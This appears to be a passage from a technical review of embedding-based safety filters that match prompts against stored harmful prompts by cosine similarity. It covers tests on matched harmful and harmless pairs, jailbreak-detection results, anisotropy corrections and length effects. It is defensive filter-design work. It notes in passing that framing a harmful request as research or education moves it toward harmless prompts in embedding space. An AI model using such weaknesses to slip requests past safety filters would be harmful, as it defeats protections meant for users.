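In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) measured cosines directly on matched harmful and harmless prompts. They used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, most with a harmful counterpart. For example, a question about the best way to gut a fish is paired with one about the best way to gut a human. XSTest had counterparts for 200 of its 250 harmless prompts, and they wrote the other 50 themselves.

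Since some models give even unrelated texts high cosines, Kim and colleagues rescaled the scores. They subtracted m, the model's average cosine for random pairs of prompts, and divided by 1 − m. On this scale a typical random pair scores 0 and two identical texts score 1. These are the averages over 11 embedding models:

| Type of pair | What separates harmless from harmful | Rescaled cosine |
|---|---|---|
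| History | Question of fact or biased opinion | 0.637 |
| Context | Safe setting, such as a game, or real life | 0.592 |
| Discrimination, group | Nonsensical or real group | 0.531 |
| Definitions | Defining a harmful term or putting it to use | 0.520 |
| Privacy, fictional | Fictional character or private person | 0.503 |
| Target | Harmless or harmful target | 0.486 |
| Homonyms | Harmless or harmful sense of a word | 0.419 |
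| Privacy, public | Public body or private person | 0.386 |
| Discrimination, action | Nonsensical or real discrimination | 0.371 |
| Figurative language | Figurative or literal violence | 0.359 |

The models separated the pairs best when the difference changed what a sentence was about, as with homonyms and figures of speech. They did worst when only the framing differed. Stealing a car in a video game and stealing a real car are nearly the same topic, so their embeddings were close. For the smallest Sentence-T5 model, the unscaled cosine averaged 0.90 for context pairs and 0.72 for random pairs. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the averages were 0.66 and 0.13.

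In a second test, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 change a few words in each of 939 harmful prompts to make five harmless versions. They measured the rescaled cosine between each harmful prompt and its closest harmless version, where a lower value means the model separates the two better. The average ranged from 0.571 for LLM2vec-Mistral, which is built on a large language model, to 0.732 for a version of SimCSE, an older, smaller model. Larger Sentence-T5 models separated the prompts better than smaller ones. But LLM2vec-Llama3, then a leader on the general benchmarks, did worse than LLM2vec-Mistral, so general benchmark rankings are a poor guide to how well a model separates harmful prompts from similarly worded harmless ones.

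A filter also has to recognise harmful requests that share few words. For each of the 939 prompts, Kim and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same one of 12 categories of harm. Requests for private data and prompts built on stereotypes clustered well, even when the wording differed. Disinformation clustered worst. Its prompts include a false rumour about 5G, a fake article about a competitor and a request to spam thousands of websites, which have little in common. A small set of reference prompts will miss many of the forms that such a varied category takes.

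These models date from 2024 or earlier, the prompts are short and in English, and Kim and colleagues did not set a threshold or count errors. No published study seems to report recall and false-positive rates on such matched pairs for a filter that uses only cosine similarity to compare prompts with stored harmful prompts.

### Safe and unsafe answers to one prompt

The closest thing to such a test used answers rather than prompts. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) chose prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, so that topic alone couldn't distinguish them. He scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the average embedding of known safe answers. Across two datasets with human safety labels and four embedding models, the AUC for ranking safe answers above unsafe ones was between 0.457 and 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the dataset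 of paired answers, answer length alone did better, with an AUC of 0.595.

A class's average embedding shows where the class lies but not how it differs from the other class. Suppose the first number of an embedding tracks topic and the second tracks safety. The safe answers average (0.7, 0.1) and the unsafe ones (0.8, −0.1). Their average dot products with the safe average are 0.50 and 0.55, so the unsafe answers score higher because they are closer to the topic. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives (−0.1, 0.2), which points from unsafe to safe. Average dot products with this difference are −0.05 for safe answers and −0.10 for unsafe ones, so the safe answers now score higher.

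Using this difference instead of the safe average, Kadadekar obtained AUCs of 0.588 to 0.738 from the same embeddings, and logistic regression reached 0.632 to 0.843. The difference also did better at a fixed threshold on the dataset of paired answers. With a threshold intended to accept 5% of unsafe answers, it accepted 15% to 26% of safe answers, while similarity to the safe average accepted only 4% to 6%, about as many as random choice would. On the other human-labelled dataset, the gain was small and uncertain.

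The same argument applies to a centroid of harmful prompts, which needs harmless examples on the same topics for contrast.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) argues that BGE embeddings work well for safety because they capture a prompt's main intent. But its system passes the embeddings to a trained classifier, so the results show that embeddings can contain information about intent, but not that cosine similarity can detect it. The paper also found that presenting a harmful request as research or education moved its embedding into the region between harmful and harmless prompts.

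### Models that follow instructions

A stronger reply to all these findings is that developers can change which kind of similarity the embeddings reflect. Instruction-following embedding models take a short description of the task along with the text. Developers train them contrastively on texts paired with these descriptions, so that the same text can have different embeddings for different purposes.

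*Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested this with customer messages. The question in each test was whether a message was closer to one that expressed the same feeling or to one that expressed the same need. A model scores 100 if the question has no effect on its results and 200 if its results always match the question. Five models without an instruction scored 100, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with an instruction scored 190. This is a large effect, and the test resembles the filter's problem because it separates what a writer wants from another feature of the message.

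Luo and Chatziafratis also gave older models some of this ability without training them. An ordinary language model reads the text and then a question about it, such as "What does the customer need?" The method records how strongly the language model attends to each word just before it answers, and uses those amounts as weights when the embedding model pools its token vectors. This raised the five models from 100 to between 125 and 158.

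Instructions work less well elsewhere. On a set in which every pair of sentences comes with its own instruction, the similarity score of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was −1.7 out of 100, so it was unrelated to the human ratings. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that instruction training teaches a model to shift all the embeddings for a task rather than to pick out the relevant words. The customer-message result is more relevant to a filter, which would use one instruction for every prompt.

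*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are more worrying for a filter. The researchers instructed the same Qwen3 model to find the paragraph that answers a question, and it ranked the right paragraph first for 72.4% of questions. When they added a paraphrase of each question to the collection, the figure fell to 1.4%, because the model usually ranked the paraphrase first. Despite the instruction, the embedding stayed close to texts that resembled the question. A harmless text that resembles a harmful one could mislead a filter in much the same way.

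Myntti and colleagues partly fixed this by training the model further with paraphrases as negatives. The model then ranked the right paragraph first for 47.0% of questions with the paraphrases present and 70.6% without them. On the easier task of finding translations, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and harrier-oss-v1-0.6b had best results above 95% despite the paraphrases, without this further training. Neither study used harmful and harmless prompts, so a builder who wants to rely on an instruction such as "Represent the harm this request could cause" has to test it.

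### Models fine-tuned on safety labels

A developer can also train the embedding model on the distinction itself. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with all-mpnet-base-v2. They formed about 16,000 pairs from labelled examples and trained the model to give any two texts with the same label a higher cosine than a harmful and a harmless text. The loss is

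L = log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)])

where s_p is the cosine of a pair with the same label, s_n is the cosine of a mixed pair, λ sets the scale, and the sum runs over all combinations in a batch. The loss grows whenever a mixed pair comes close to or above a same-label pair.

They then grouped the harmful examples into clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and stored the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new input gets the score

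1 / (1 + exp[(d_h − d_b)/T])

where d_h and d_b are 1 minus its cosine with the nearest harmful and the nearest harmless prototype, and T controls how sharply the score changes. For example, with d_h = 0.2, d_b = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the score is 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. The decision still rests on cosines, but the harmless prototypes provide the contrast that a purely harmful reference set lacks.

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of cosine similarity from 78.7% to 95.2% on WildJailbreak, whose test prompts include harmless ones written to look like attacks, and from 79.3% to 94.1% on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. A classifier trained on the same fine-tuned embeddings was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate on each. So cosine similarity can separate harmful from harmless prompts well once the model has learned from similar examples.

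They are much worse at separating new kinds of prompts. Qiu and Li fine-tuned on each of four datasets and tested on the other three. Average accuracy was 68%, excluding two combinations in which the datasets shared some prompts. The model had apparently learned a lot that was specific to its training dataset.

The method also still depended partly on vocabulary after fine-tuning. One of the datasets contains conversations that use harmful words but have a harmless aim. The fine-tuned method flagged 45% of these and none of the conversations in which both the words and the aim were harmless. Trained detectors also over-block conversations with harmful words and a harmless aim, and in this test the classifier that used the same embeddings flagged every conversation.

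Fine-tuning also makes a similarity filter less appealing. The method used between 12,000 and 16,000 labelled examples on the two prompt collections, including those used to set the threshold. After each round of training, the operator must embed the whole reference set again.

### The matched-pair check

Since neither a benchmark score nor a model's description settles the matter, a builder should measure it on the filter's own subject:

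1. Choose harmful prompts of the kinds the filter has to block. Call each one an anchor.
2. For each anchor, write a look-alike: a harmless text on the same topic in similar words. Include warnings, news reports, requests for help, negations, swapped roles and changed quantities. XSTest is a good model, because, as *aiXamine* (2025) describes, its builders turned harmless prompts into harmful ones with minimal edits.
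3. For each anchor, write a reworded request: a prompt with the same harmful aim and as few shared words as possible.
4. Embed everything with the pooling, prefix and instruction that the filter will use, and compute each anchor's cosine with its look-alike and its reworded request.
5. Compare the two sets of cosines. The more the look-alikes overlap with the reworded requests, the more the score depends on topic and wording.

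Here is an example with invented numbers for six anchors and two embedding models:

| Anchor | Model A, reworded | Model A, look-alike | Model B, reworded | Model B, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

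For Model A, the reworded harmful requests and the harmless look-alikes have nearly the same range of scores. The harmful request scores higher in 13 of the 36 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.36. A threshold of 0.65 would block three of the six harmful requests and three of the six look-alikes. Lowering it to 0.48 would block all six harmful requests but also five look-alikes. Raising it to 0.75 would block two look-alikes and no harmful requests.

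For Model B, the reworded request scores higher than the look-alike in 35 of the 36 combinations, an AUC of 0.97. A threshold of 0.75 blocks five harmful requests and no harmless texts. The look-alike for anchor 3 scores 0.72, far above the others, so the builder should read that pair and write more pairs like it. The builder should compare the models by how much the harmful and harmless scores overlap, not by their average cosines, because some models give higher scores overall than others.

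This comparison deliberately uses harmful requests in distant wording and harmless texts in close wording, which is the hardest case and a common one in practice. Adding the other two combinations that Frias used, harmful requests in close wording and harmless texts in distant wording, can show whether a poor result comes from wording or from intent. If a model separates harmful from harmless texts when the wording is equally close, its embeddings contain information about intent, and fine-tuning or a trained classifier may be able to use it. If it doesn't, a different model is more likely to work.

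Six anchors are enough to show the arithmetic but not to choose a model. With ten pairs per cell, most of Frias's separate results were compatible with guessing. Someone other than the builder should also write a second set. One repair Frias tried, which accounted for shared words, scored 0.75 on the texts used to develop it but 0.53 on texts from a separate session.

Finally, the builder should compare the same look-alikes and reworded requests with the full reference set, after removing any copies of them from it, because either may be far from its own anchor but close to another stored prompt.

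## Measuring and removing the directions all texts share

Many embedding models give unrelated texts high cosines because of anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings around a few shared directions. In some models, anisotropy raises all scores by about the same amount, which only makes thresholds copied from elsewhere unreliable. In others, it also changes which texts score as most alike. A builder can tell which is happening by measuring a few thousand embeddings, and can often fix the problem without any training.

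### A narrow cone

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied the vectors that three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, compute for words in sentences. In almost every layer, the vectors lay in a narrow cone, so randomly chosen words had an average cosine above 0, the value expected if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. When the average is that high, a high cosine is weak evidence that two words are related. For example, if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are further apart than two random words typically are.

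Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few positions in the vector. A cosine is a sum with one term per position, aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), so they could calculate how much each position contributed to the average cosine of random tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, one of the 768 positions contributed 76% and three together contributed 97%. In the last layer of another model, XLNet, one position averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two older models that store one fixed vector per word, no position contributed more than about 11%.

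Those were raw hidden states. Models trained to compare whole texts are usually less crowded, but they differ a great deal. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded Reddit comments with three models and found these average cosines between random pairs:

- 0.924 for DeBERTa-v3, a language model that nobody had trained to compare texts
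- 0.520 for BGE-base-en-v1.5, an embedding model trained for similarity
- 0.111 for all-mpnet-base-v2, also trained for similarity

### The shared-direction formula

A simple model shows what these averages do to a threshold. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and contains the same amount of one shared direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 in that direction, and let m be the share of each embedding's squared length that lies along it. Each embedding is then

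x = √m · u + √(1 − m) · y

where y, the remainder, has length 1, stands at a right angle to u and holds whatever is particular to the text. Multiplying out the dot product of two such embeddings gives four terms. The two that combine u with a remainder are zero, which leaves

cos(x₁, x₂) = m + (1 − m) · cos(y₁, y₂)

For example, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) share the 0.8 in the first position, so m is 0.64. Their remainders, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0, but the full vectors have a cosine of 0.64.

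If the remainders of unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0, the average cosine of random pairs equals m. In Liu and Shu's figures for the three models, the strongest single direction held 92.5%, 52.5% and 12.6% of the embeddings' squared length, close to the 92.4%, 52.0% and 11.1% that the formula predicts.

Solving for the remainders shows how similar two texts must be, apart from what all texts share, to reach a threshold of 0.85. The answer is (0.85 − m) / (1 − m):

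| Model | m | Remainder cosine needed to reach 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| BGE-base-en-v1.5 | 0.520 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.924 | −0.97 |

A filter with this threshold requires a closer match on mpnet than on BGE. On DeBERTa it blocks nearly everything, because a text would get through only if its remainder pointed almost exactly away from every reference. The formula gives an equivalent of the mpnet threshold for BGE of 0.520 + 0.480 × 0.83 = 0.92. This is only a starting point, since the two models' remainders may behave differently.

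Adding m and multiplying by 1 − m changes every score in the same way, so the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same. Hugging Face's *e5 large* model card attributes the E5 model's high cosines, which lie between about 0.7 and 1.0, to a low training temperature of 0.01. It argues that the high scores should not matter, because search and similarity tasks depend on relative order. That holds for a search engine but not for a filter, which applies a fixed threshold.

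The value of m also depends on the texts. Liu and Shu got 0.48 for BGE and 0.02 for mpnet on answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The average cosine of random pairs is nearly equal to the squared length of the average embedding. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) measured the length of the average embedding for 38 models on Wikipedia sentences. It was 0.59 for the same BGE model, so m was about 0.35, and 0.82 for the previous version, so m was about 0.67. An operator who upgraded from the previous version and kept the same threshold would have a very different filter.

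### When the ranking suffers

The formula assumes that all texts contain the same amount of the shared direction. If one text has the share m₁ and another has m₂, their cosine is

√(m₁m₂) + √((1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)) · cos(y₁, y₂)

Suppose a reference has a share of 0.52, and its remainder cosine is 0.5 with a harmful prompt and 0.3 with a harmless one. If both prompts also have a share of 0.52, they score 0.76 and 0.66, in the right order. But if the harmful prompt has a share of 0.3 and the harmless one 0.7, they score 0.68 and 0.72. The harmless prompt now ranks higher only because it is a more typical text. Shares do vary in practice. In Liu and Shu's comments, the share rose with the length of the text for both DeBERTa and BGE.

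A position with very large values can distort cosine scores even more. Suppose the first number in every vector is 10 and the other two carry the meaning. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, and two copies of either have a cosine of 1. The scores are close together, but they still follow meaning. Now suppose the first number is 10 for texts that end in a full stop and −10 for texts that do not. Two texts with the same ending have a cosine of about 0.99 and two with different endings about −0.99, whatever they mean, so the ranking reflects punctuation. Yet if both endings are equally common, random pairs average about 0, and the usual measure of anisotropy shows no problem.

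Punctuation is a realistic example. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominating positions in their models reacted strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. They deleted these positions and compared the new cosines with the old to see how far the positions controlled the ranking. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines computed after deleting one of the 768 positions explained only 5% of the variation in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, deleting three positions lowered the figure to 23%. Setting the dominating positions to zero barely changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so the cosine mostly measured something the models hardly used.

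### A one-number check

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, looked for a measurement that would show when cosine is unreliable. The study compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models, from small sentence-embedding models to language models with seven billion parameters. It used seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or whether one sentence follows from the other, and scored each measure by the rank correlation between its output and the labels.

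The check that worked best takes a sample of embeddings, computes the variance of each position, and divides the largest variance by the sum of all the variances. If four positions have variances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.6. Because the check uses variance, it catches the full-stop example above and ignores a position whose value is large but constant.

Parupudi called a model crowded if the check's result exceeded 0.01. On the ten models below that threshold, no measure improved usefully on cosine, and the best alternative gained only 0.001 on average. On the nine crowded models, the best alternative gained 0.055, and a single measure that compares the rank order of the numbers in two vectors instead of their values achieved nearly all of that gain. Across all nineteen models, the check's result had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the size of the gain, or 0.91 without GPT-2,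 an extreme case. The average cosine of random pairs had a weaker correlation of 0.69.

Cosine training alone did not explain the result. E5-Mistral had cosine training, but its embeddings were still crowded together, and the alternatives improved on cosine. The alternatives did not help with multilingual BERT, whose embeddings were well spread even without such training. Model size, pooling method and vector length did not explain the pattern either.

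Parupudi then removed the suspected cause, the ten strongest directions of variation, from the crowded models. This raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the other measures' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the ten strongest directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions held useful information.

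The 0.01 threshold is only a rough guide, because the same value means more unevenness in a larger model. Perfectly even variances would give 0.0013 in a model with 768 positions and 0.0002 in one with 4,096. The texts were also all short and mostly in English, and none of the datasets was about harm.

### Centring

Centring subtracts the average embedding from every embedding:

1. Embed a large sample of ordinary texts.
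2. Average the embeddings to get μ.
3. Replace every embedding x, including the stored references, with x − μ.
4. Divide the result by its length.

In the earlier example, if μ is (0.8, 0, 0), subtracting it and rescaling to unit length turns the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine falls from 0.64 to 0. The filter only has to store one extra vector and do one subtraction per position, without running the embedding model on the references again.

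If all texts contain the same amount of the shared direction, centring only rescales the scores, and moving the threshold would do just as well. It can improve the ranking only when the amounts differ, and then plain subtraction doesn't quite remove them. With μ = (0.8, 0), the embedding (0.9, 0.44) becomes (0.1, 0.44), which still contains some of the shared direction. Ren and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that removes the whole component:

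x − (x · û)û, where û = μ / ‖μ‖

This turns (0.9, 0.44) into (0, 0.44). It also tolerates errors in the estimated length of μ, because it uses only μ's direction. On search tasks it did better than subtraction for 35 of the 38 models.

The last step, dividing by the length, can amplify noise. If 98% of an embedding's squared length lies along the shared direction, the remainder has a length of only 0.14. Restoring it to length 1 multiplies it by seven, along with any noise in it. Liu and Shu showed that this can reverse a real result. They re-analysed an experiment in which people who received one story idea from an AI wrote more similar stories than people who received none. The raw cosines from all three of their models confirmed the effect. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike in all three. Those stories lay closer to the average, so their remainders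 were shorter, and rescaling hid that closeness by amplifying the noise. In a filter, the most ordinary inputs are most at risk, because their rescaled remainders could land near a reference by accident. An operator can log the length before rescaling and check whether false positives concentrate among the short remainders.

The sample for μ should come from ordinary traffic, not from the reference set. The harmful examples in that set have features of harm in common as well as the features all texts share, so subtracting their average would remove some of the signal the filter uses to detect harm.

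### Removing leading components

Centring does nothing about a direction along which texts vary enormously. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the average made cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three positions still controlled the scores. The next step up is a method called all-but-the-top:

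1. Centre the sample as above, without rescaling.
2. Find the principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them.
3. For each of the first D components v, replace x with x − (x · v)v.
4. Divide the result by its length.

If the embeddings vary most along the first axis, removing one component (D = 1) turns the centred vector (5, 0.3, 0.4) into (0, 0.3, 0.4), which becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to unit length. Each removed component requires one more stored vector and one more dot product per input. A more serious problem is that a removed component may carry meaning. If the sample contains many harmful prompts, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may be one of the strongest directions, and this method would delete it.

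The right number of directions to remove, D, is hard to know in advance. The paper that introduced the method suggests dividing the number of dimensions by 100, which gives about seven for a 768-dimensional embedding. Timkey and van Schijndel found the results very sensitive to the choice. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did better with only one direction removed, and no value of D helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer.

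They had more consistent success with standardising, which subtracts each position's average and then divides by its standard deviation. This stops a position whose values range over hundreds from counting more than the others, without removing any direction. The filter stores only the averages and standard deviations, and the method doesn't require choosing D. Replacing the numbers in each vector with their ranks also helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising. For example, (180, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) becomes (4, 3, 1, 2), so 180 counts only as the largest of four values. Ranking needs no sample, and the filter can still compare the ranked vectors by cosine after subtracting the average rank.

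### Whitening

Whitening rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the sample, which records how each pair of positions varies together, the steps are:

1. Centre the sample and compute Σ.
2. Factor it as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and Λ lists the variance along each.
3. Replace x with Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ), which divides each component by its standard deviation.
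4. Divide the result by its length.

A common variant, ZCA whitening, then multiplies the result by U, a rotation that leaves all cosines unchanged. For 768-number embeddings, the filter stores a matrix of about 590,000 numbers and does as many multiplications per input. This is quick, but estimating the matrix takes far more text than estimating an average.

Whitening removes anisotropy. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), it brought the average cosine of random vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models tested. But it gives every direction equal weight, so a direction in which texts barely differ, and in which most of the difference may be noise, counts as much as the one that best separates texts by subject.

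### What the corrections gain

Ren and colleagues ran the corrections on five models, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences to estimate the averages and components. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, over between 333 and 462 benchmark tasks per model:

| Model | m | Subtract average | Remove average direction | Remove 1 component | Remove 3 components | Whiten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
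| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.72 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.58 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.35 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.35 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

The mild corrections helped most where m was large and did nothing for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had little to correct. None of these corrections gained a full point. Across all 38 models, removing the average direction clearly improved classification for 29 and clearly harmed it for none, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately added models with a large m. A builder who already uses a good embedding model will probably gain little from any of these methods.

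Whitening made all five models worse. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found larger losses when they trained classifiers on whitened embeddings from eight models. Accuracy fell in 55 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, and the average loss per model ranged from 2.5 to 15 points. The worst losses came from LLaMA embeddings with 4,096 numbers, on datasets of 1,500 to 10,700 texts. Estimation error may explain some of those losses, since a few thousand texts are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size reliably. But it cannot explain the losses Ren and colleagues found with 100,000 sentences. On ratings of sentence similarity, whitening helped plain BERT and LLaMA but not models already fine-tuned to compare texts.

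### Why an even spread is not the goal

Whitening spread LLaMA 2's embeddings almost perfectly evenly but cut their average accuracy from 81% to 66%. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) offers an explanation. Good clusters need small distances within each group and large distances between groups. Mickus et al. derive that a perfectly even spread needs large distances between all points, including those in the same group. Both goals can be fully met only if every point is in its own group.

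Suppose a filter receives equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each group scatters around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both directions. Two harmful texts at (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.92. Over the whole sample, the standard deviations are 1.02 and 0.2, and the first is larger because that direction separates harmful texts from harmless ones. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which moves the two texts to (0.98, 1) and (0.98, −1) and lowers their cosine to −0.02.

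Mickus and colleagues also tested the idea by adjusting embeddings step by step to suit a linear classifier on four tasks. As the groups became tighter, the spread became less even, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. The experiment followed only the embeddings being adjusted, not new texts, and the proof concerns the ideal end point, so moderate corrections can still help. Mickus and colleagues note that studies of graded similarity have often found a more even spread useful. A similarity filter needs some tightness and some evenness, because it uses a graded score to make a yes-or-no decision.

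Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, found no relationship between how evenly embeddings spread across directions and how well the documents clustered. They tested 80 settings that combined two models, two ways of using their layers, five datasets and four treatments of the embeddings. The correlations lay between −0.15 and 0.07, even when the clustering method used cosines. One treatment improved the clusters while making the embeddings less even in most cases.

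Strong models also differ widely in how crowded their embeddings are. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports average cosines between random sentences of about 0.8 for e5-large, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.2 for all-mpnet, though the three perform about equally well in practice. The shared-direction formula predicts this pattern if most of the crowding comes from shifting every embedding equally. Gao and colleagues argue that crowding harms search only when it comes from pooling texts whose subject changes from sentence to sentence.

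The evidence is more favourable to correction in anomaly detection, where a system looks for inputs unlike a collection of normal ones. A filter that stores harmless examples and flags whatever lies far from them works in a similar way. *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi, 2026) turned benchmark classification tasks into anomaly detection tests. Standard detectors often rely on distances and make assumptions about the shape of the data that crowded embeddings can violate. Models trained for similarity had a geometry better suited to the detectors, and a simple processing step applied to the embeddings improved detection significantly. The study supports trying a correction on a filter that measures distance from normal traffic, but it doesn't directly address matching against harmful examples.

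### Choosing a correction

With such mixed results, a builder has to test corrections on the filter's own data:

1. Embed several thousand ordinary inputs with the pooling and prefix that the filter will use.
2. Compute the average cosine of random pairs, the dot product of each input with the average direction, and the largest position's share of the total variance.
3. If that share is well below 0.01 and the dot products are nearly equal, leave the embeddings alone. A high average cosine then only affects where the threshold should go.
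4. If the share is high, try another embedding model first. Even after Parupudi removed ten directions, the crowded models averaged 0.417, while the well-spread ones averaged 0.602 with no correction.
5. If the model has to stay, or if the dot products vary a lot, compare the uncorrected scores with three alternatives: removing the average direction, removing one to ten components, and standardising. Use labelled harmful and harmless inputs that played no part in estimating the correction, and compare recall at the false-positive rate the filter can afford as well as AUC.

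The operator has to apply the same stored average and components to the references and to every input, and then choose the threshold again. The average and components must always be recomputed for a new embedding model, and sometimes for a new prefix. For multilingual-e5-large-instruct, Ren and colleagues found that the average over ten languages pointed within 13 degrees of the English average. Adding an instruction to classify the text rotated the average by 30 degrees, while an instruction to search for relevant passages rotated it by 8 degrees.

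## Handling long texts

Length distorts cosine scores in two opposite ways. Drift raises the scores of long harmless texts against every reference, because many models move their embeddings towards the direction that all texts share as texts get longer. Dilution lowers the scores of long texts that contain a harmful passage, because the rest of the text pulls the embedding away from the passage. A filter with a single threshold can therefore block long harmless texts and miss long harmful ones.

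### Drift towards the shared direction

To measure drift, Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. For DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. For BGE, which is trained for similarity, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, so such training does not by itself prevent drift. For mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

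Whole comments followed the same pattern as the cut ones. Random pairs had an average DeBERTa cosine of 0.879 when both comments were under 15 words, and 0.970 when both were over 120. Drift also depends on the kind of text, so a builder has to measure it on the filter's own inputs. On answers from Stack Exchange, BGE's average hardly changed with length, while mpnet's fell until the answers reached about 40 words.

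The shared-direction formula shows how drift affects a threshold. Suppose a filter uses BGE with references about ten words long and a threshold of 0.75. If the shared direction accounts for 0.452 of a ten-word text's squared length and 0.612 of a 150-word text's, unrelated inputs score 0.45 against the references when they are short and √(0.452 × 0.612) = 0.53 when they are long. If a short input and a long input each have a cosine of 0.5 with a reference after the shared direction is removed, the short one scores 0.73 and passes, while the long one scores 0.76 and is over the threshold.

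### The length-only placebo

Drift in text length can also make a test result look like a difference in content. Liu had earlier reported that, after December 2022, comments by conservative users of one Reddit forum became more alike relative to their previous trend, while comments by liberal users of another forum changed far less. Liu measured similarity by the average cosine of DeBERTa embeddings. But the conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The average cosine fell as the comments got shorter and levelled off when their length did, and Liu originally mistook the levelling for a change in what people wrote.

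To measure how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months. This discarded the original topics, authors and dates. Over fifty repeats, the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups on average. Because short real comments may differ from long ones in subject, Liu and Shu also built artificial data by cutting comments from a single pool to the observed lengths, and these data reproduced 78% of the difference.

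Text length can make a filter's test results misleading. Many jailbreak prompts are much longer than ordinary questions, so a score that mostly tracks length could separate the two groups in a test but then block long, harmless documents in real use.

### Why centring leaves a length effect

Before Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding, DeBERTa's average cosine rose steadily with comment length. Afterwards, it fell from 0.337 for comments cut to ten words to 0.026 at forty words, then rose to 0.321 at 150.

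Centring can make cosine similarity depend on text length, because texts of different lengths have different average embeddings and centring subtracts the same average from all of them. Suppose one position in the embedding is 0.6 for short texts, 0.8 for medium ones and 1.0 for long ones. Subtracting 0.8 leaves −0.2, 0 and 0.2. This position then adds 0.04 to the dot product of two short texts or two long ones, but subtracts 0.04 from that of a short text and a long one. If a filter centres its embeddings and stores only short references, long inputs may score too low.

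Removing the strongest direction didn't reliably solve the problem either. Liu and Shu had more success when they left the embeddings uncentred and compared only comments of similar length, using five length bands with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. The spurious difference between the groups was then small and no longer statistically significant for any of the three models. A filter could similarly use separate references or thresholds for different lengths.

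### The dilution theorem

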